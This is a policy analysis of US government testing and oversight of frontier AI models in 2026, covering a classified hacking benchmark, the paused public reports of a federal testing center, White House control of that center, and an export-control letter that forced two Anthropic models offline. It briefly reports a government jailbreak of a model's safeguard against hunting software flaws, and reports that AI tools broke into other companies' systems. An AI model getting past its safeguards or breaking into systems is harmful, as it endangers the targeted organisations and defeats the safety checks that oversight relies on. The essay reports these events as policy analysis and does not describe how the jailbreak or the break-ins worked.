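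| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order of June 2026 | The center's duties and the AI Action Plan, both from 2025 |
| Lead | The NSA and three departments | The center |
| Benchmark | Classified, due within 60 days | The center's own tests, with no deadline |
| Threshold | The NSA director sets it | None announced |
| Access before release | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Voluntary, length unpublished |
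| Use of the result | Early access for defenders | No stated procedure |

The national security memorandum does not fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service dates it to June 5 and Klare to June 6. Its testing guidance covers AI systems that the security agencies adopt. It also tells the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. That work protects AI from theft and sabotage but would not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

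In August the White House was also trying to rebuild its biological defenses. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reported that staff cuts early in Trump's second term had depleted its expertise. Three former officials said that as many as 30 people were working on biological security in the White House at the end of Biden's term. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* also linked the rebuilding to fears of AI-enabled attacks. A larger biodefense staff could use test results but would depend on others to produce them.

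The Belfer Center's report from the same month, by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, has a 15-page appendix on legislative proposals for biosecurity and AI, and another on the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to make companies report their tests. As of early December, no published directive had included provisions for biology like those for hacking in the June order.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

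The departments met their deadline. On August 3 a White House official said the administration had finalized the tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen reported that officials would discuss the tests with the companies and had invited Anthropic to a meeting the next day.

The tests measure how well a model can find and attack weaknesses in software and combine several steps into a break-in, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The official would not say which metrics would apply, how the government would disclose results, or when the tests would start. Officials were still working out all three with the companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the firms facing the tests knew more about them than the public did.

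Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework, which explains how the process works, is unclassified and the White House did not publish it. The White House had still not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because if they leak, developers can train on them and attackers can learn which weaknesses the government worries about. Publishing a framework that explains who tests a model, for how long, and who receives the result would create neither risk. While the framework is private, outsiders also cannot check whether the agencies added biology on their own initiative. They probably did not, since the official described the tests as cybersecurity tests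 and the order contains no instruction to go further.

Supporters argue that a voluntary scheme now is better than a mandatory one years late, and that any early access is better than testing after release. These are reasonable arguments for having the framework, but neither is a reason for the government to keep its terms private.

### The pause on public reports

The Journal published its story on June 9. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the new order. The center would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

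No official publicly explained the pause. The Journal's sources connected it to the order, and the newspaper reported that it came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons development. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing, so the pause may have had as much to do with a dispute over who should do that work as with secrecy.

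If the Journal's account is right, concern about biological weapons helped justify publishing less, though that concern had not been enough to get biology into the executive order a week earlier. Each decision can be defended separately. Published details about a model's biological capability could help someone who wants to cause harm, and a classified hacking benchmark was the urgent need after Mythos. Together, the decisions leave the public with less information about models' biological capabilities, which the government has no dedicated process for testing.

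Trump's order is also unclear about who may release results. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Ropes & Gray took this to mean the decision about which models are covered, while Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took it to mean the decision about when to share. If Budd is right, an intelligence agency also controls what outside researchers learn from the benchmark. The order does not provide for public reports under either reading.

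Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on June 26, and his office released the letter four days later (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the aim of protecting critical infrastructure, but asked them to let the center continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that open findings help other researchers and companies that build models and benchmarks, and that the center's public reports on DeepSeek had shown American businesses the security flaws in Chinese models.

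The letter does not mention biology. Budd's second argument would not help much with biology anyway, because it is a reason for publishing unfavorable findings about Chinese models, and the harder decision is whether to publish such findings about American models.

More questions followed in August, when Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to the November 8 Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News. The AP also wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research", but the dates show that this is wrong if taken literally.

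| Date in 2026 | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | The center reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
| June 9 | The Journal reports the pause | – |
| July 17 | The center reports on GLM-5.2 | Chinese model, with American models for comparison |
| July 23 | The center and the UK institute report on Kimi K3 | Chinese model |
| September 17 | The center reports on GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
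| November 8 | AP writes that publication has stopped | – |
| November 24 | NIST releases the draft guide to uplift studies | Test methods |

The center published three evaluations in the year before the pause and three in the 100 days after it. The pause may have applied only to reviews of American models. Gizmodo's description suggests this, since it referred to the center's work with companies on models before release, but no official has confirmed it. The pause could also have been short, ending by July 17, when the GLM-5.2 report came out, 38 days after the Journal's story. That explanation fits the evidence less well, because members of Congress were still asking about missing reports in August.

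Even then, the pause had exceptions. The July report on GLM-5.2, published while the pause was supposedly in force, included hacking and science scores for Anthropic and OpenAI models because the center needed a comparison for the Chinese model. It also contained the only result from a test written specifically for biology that the center has published since its first renaming.

The center's last report devoted to an American model was its test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, nearly 18 months before the instruction to pause. The pause therefore can't explain why there were no public biological findings about American models in 2025. It may explain why there have been none since, although the center by then had wider access and had begun to include American scores in its reports. AP's sentence is accurate if "research" means evaluations of American models. When the story appeared, the center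 had released no evaluation of any kind for seven weeks.

### Who directs the center

The center still formally belongs to NIST and reports to NIST's director, but control of it began to shift in the spring. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on October 12 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. That places the invitation around April, when a new director lasted only days. The invitation explains why Budd addressed his June letter to two White House officials and copied Lutnick.

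The White House wanted more testing at the time. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a sharp change from the earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails. The White House became more involved with the center during this period, and one of the co-managers then helped stop the center from publishing.

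By October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials, whom Reuters did not name, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Four weeks after the Reuters story, AP cited two former government officials who said that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two stories may describe the same change at different stages, but neither confirms that the three officials have moved.

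Other officials also gained influence. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bessent's department is the first named in the order's instructions on testing. The White House also told AP that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers.

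Critics quoted by AP fear that the White House could politicize decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Before the move became known, the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued that cuts to agencies and the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. Supporters of the move argue that a small office close to the president gets more attention and perhaps more money.

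Nobody has publicly shown that an official changed a finding. The more realistic danger is that an official could choose which reports to publish without altering any results. The record so far is consistent with selective publication, since all six evaluations published since June 2025 are of Chinese models. But this is weak evidence against the co-managers, because two of the six came out before Lutnick invited them to help run the center, and the White House had told the center to publish on Chinese models in the Action Plan of July 2025.

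Findings about biology are more vulnerable to selective release than findings about hacking. Outside researchers can often rediscover a software flaw, and real incidents tend to reveal a model's hacking ability, as they did that summer. Tests of biological capability use unpublished questions, and nobody wants a real incident to reveal what a model can do. Private testers such as SecureBio provide some check, because they could contradict a reassuring government statement about a model they had also examined. They couldn't contradict a statement that rested on classified knowledge.

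The case for closeness to the White House is stronger than its critics allow, at least in theory. The center can't stop a release, so a worrying test result is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Kratsios runs the White House science office, which the Action Plan assigned to help DNA suppliers share information about suspicious customers. He would be among the first who needed to know if the center found that a model had become good at evading the suppliers' checks. Under the old arrangement, the finding would have gone through NIST and the Commerce Department first.

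The extra money had not arrived by November, and the decision belongs to Congress, so being near the president may not help much.

Some of the conflict would disappear if the White House received the results and NIST decided what to publish. AP made a comparison with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. Carmakers and politicians do not choose whether drivers see the results. No rule exists on what the center must publish, but one would be possible, although biological findings would need more redaction than crash tests do.

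### What the government can do with a bad result

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which the company had launched on June 9. In a June 12 letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of both models and to stop foreign nationals from using them, whether they lived in the United States or abroad. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone.

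According to Global Government Forum, the administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get hold of the models and use them in cyberattacks. Anthropic said the government believed it had found a jailbreak for a safeguard that stops Fable from looking for software flaws to attack. The company said this did not justify the restrictions, because the jailbreak had exposed only "minor" flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It said such action could "essentially halt" new frontier models if applied broadly.

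The letter did not contradict the text of the June order. The order's ban on licensing applies only to its section on testing, and another section preserves departments' existing legal authority. Lutnick used export control powers. In July, the Congressional Research Service compared the two approaches and suggested that Congress examine how the suspension affects companies' willingness to cooperate.

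A developer might let government testers see a model earlier, to avoid a shutdown three days after launch. Or it might cooperate less, fearing that any weakness it helps testers find could end up in a letter from the Secretary of Commerce. The center is in the same department as the officials who enforce export controls, so developers have some reason to ask where its results go. Global Government Forum's account does not credit the center with finding the jailbreak.

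If the center's biologists found, a week after a model's release, that it gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, they would tell the developer first. If the developer strengthened its safeguards, as OpenAI did when SecureBio reported the flaw it had found, no one would need to force it to act. If the developer refused, Lutnick could try another letter, but three features of the biological case would make a letter harder to use well.

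Export controls target foreigners, so they suit a fear of Chinese or Russian spies. But much of the worry about novices concerns lone attackers and small groups, who may be American. The June letter cut off everyone only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest. A company that checked its customers' nationality could obey such a letter and still serve an American planning an attack.

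The evidence would also be easier to dispute. In its reply about hacking, Anthropic in effect made an argument about uplift, claiming that users gained nothing they could not get from other models. Answering that claim in biology would take a large controlled study with people, which the center can't afford, and the government has not announced how much uplift would be too much. Officials would have to base their decision on test scores and expert opinion, and the company could say that neither proves a risk.

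The government also cannot withdraw every model. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because they ran on computers it controlled or paid for. Copies of an open-weight model would already be on other people's machines, and a Chinese developer would have no reason to obey an order to withdraw it. The government could then only strengthen defenses elsewhere, for example by warning DNA suppliers what to look for.

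An order given before release would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would come closer to the licensing that Trump has ruled out, and officials would need a threshold for biology to apply it consistently. In October, Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity chief, wrote in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) that biosecurity for AI needs clear triggers for action before a crisis, as well as voluntary safeguards. The National Academies committee had asked for such thresholds in March 2025.

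### The September accord

On September 29, Trump published another voluntary measure, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a pact with six AI companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Its commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). CBS News reported that the companies signed as calls for tighter guardrails were mounting (*Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

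Under the June order, test results go to the NSA and other security agencies, and under the center's agreements they go to the center and the developer. An auditor under the accord instead reports to a committee of the company's own board. If the auditor found that the company had ignored a warning about its model's biological capability, the directors would learn of it, but the published commitments do not require anyone to tell the government.

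The accord's signatories also differ from the companies that have testing agreements with the center. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but NIST has announced no testing agreement with either. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have done both, so there are at most four developers for which a government official could compare an auditor's assessment of the company's controls with the center's assessment of its models.

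Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have an incentive to expose each other's failures, and some have the skill to find them. But a company can examine a rival's model only as a customer would, with the safeguards on, unless the rival grants more access. It would also have an obvious interest in the result. According to AP, by November the administration had not announced how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.
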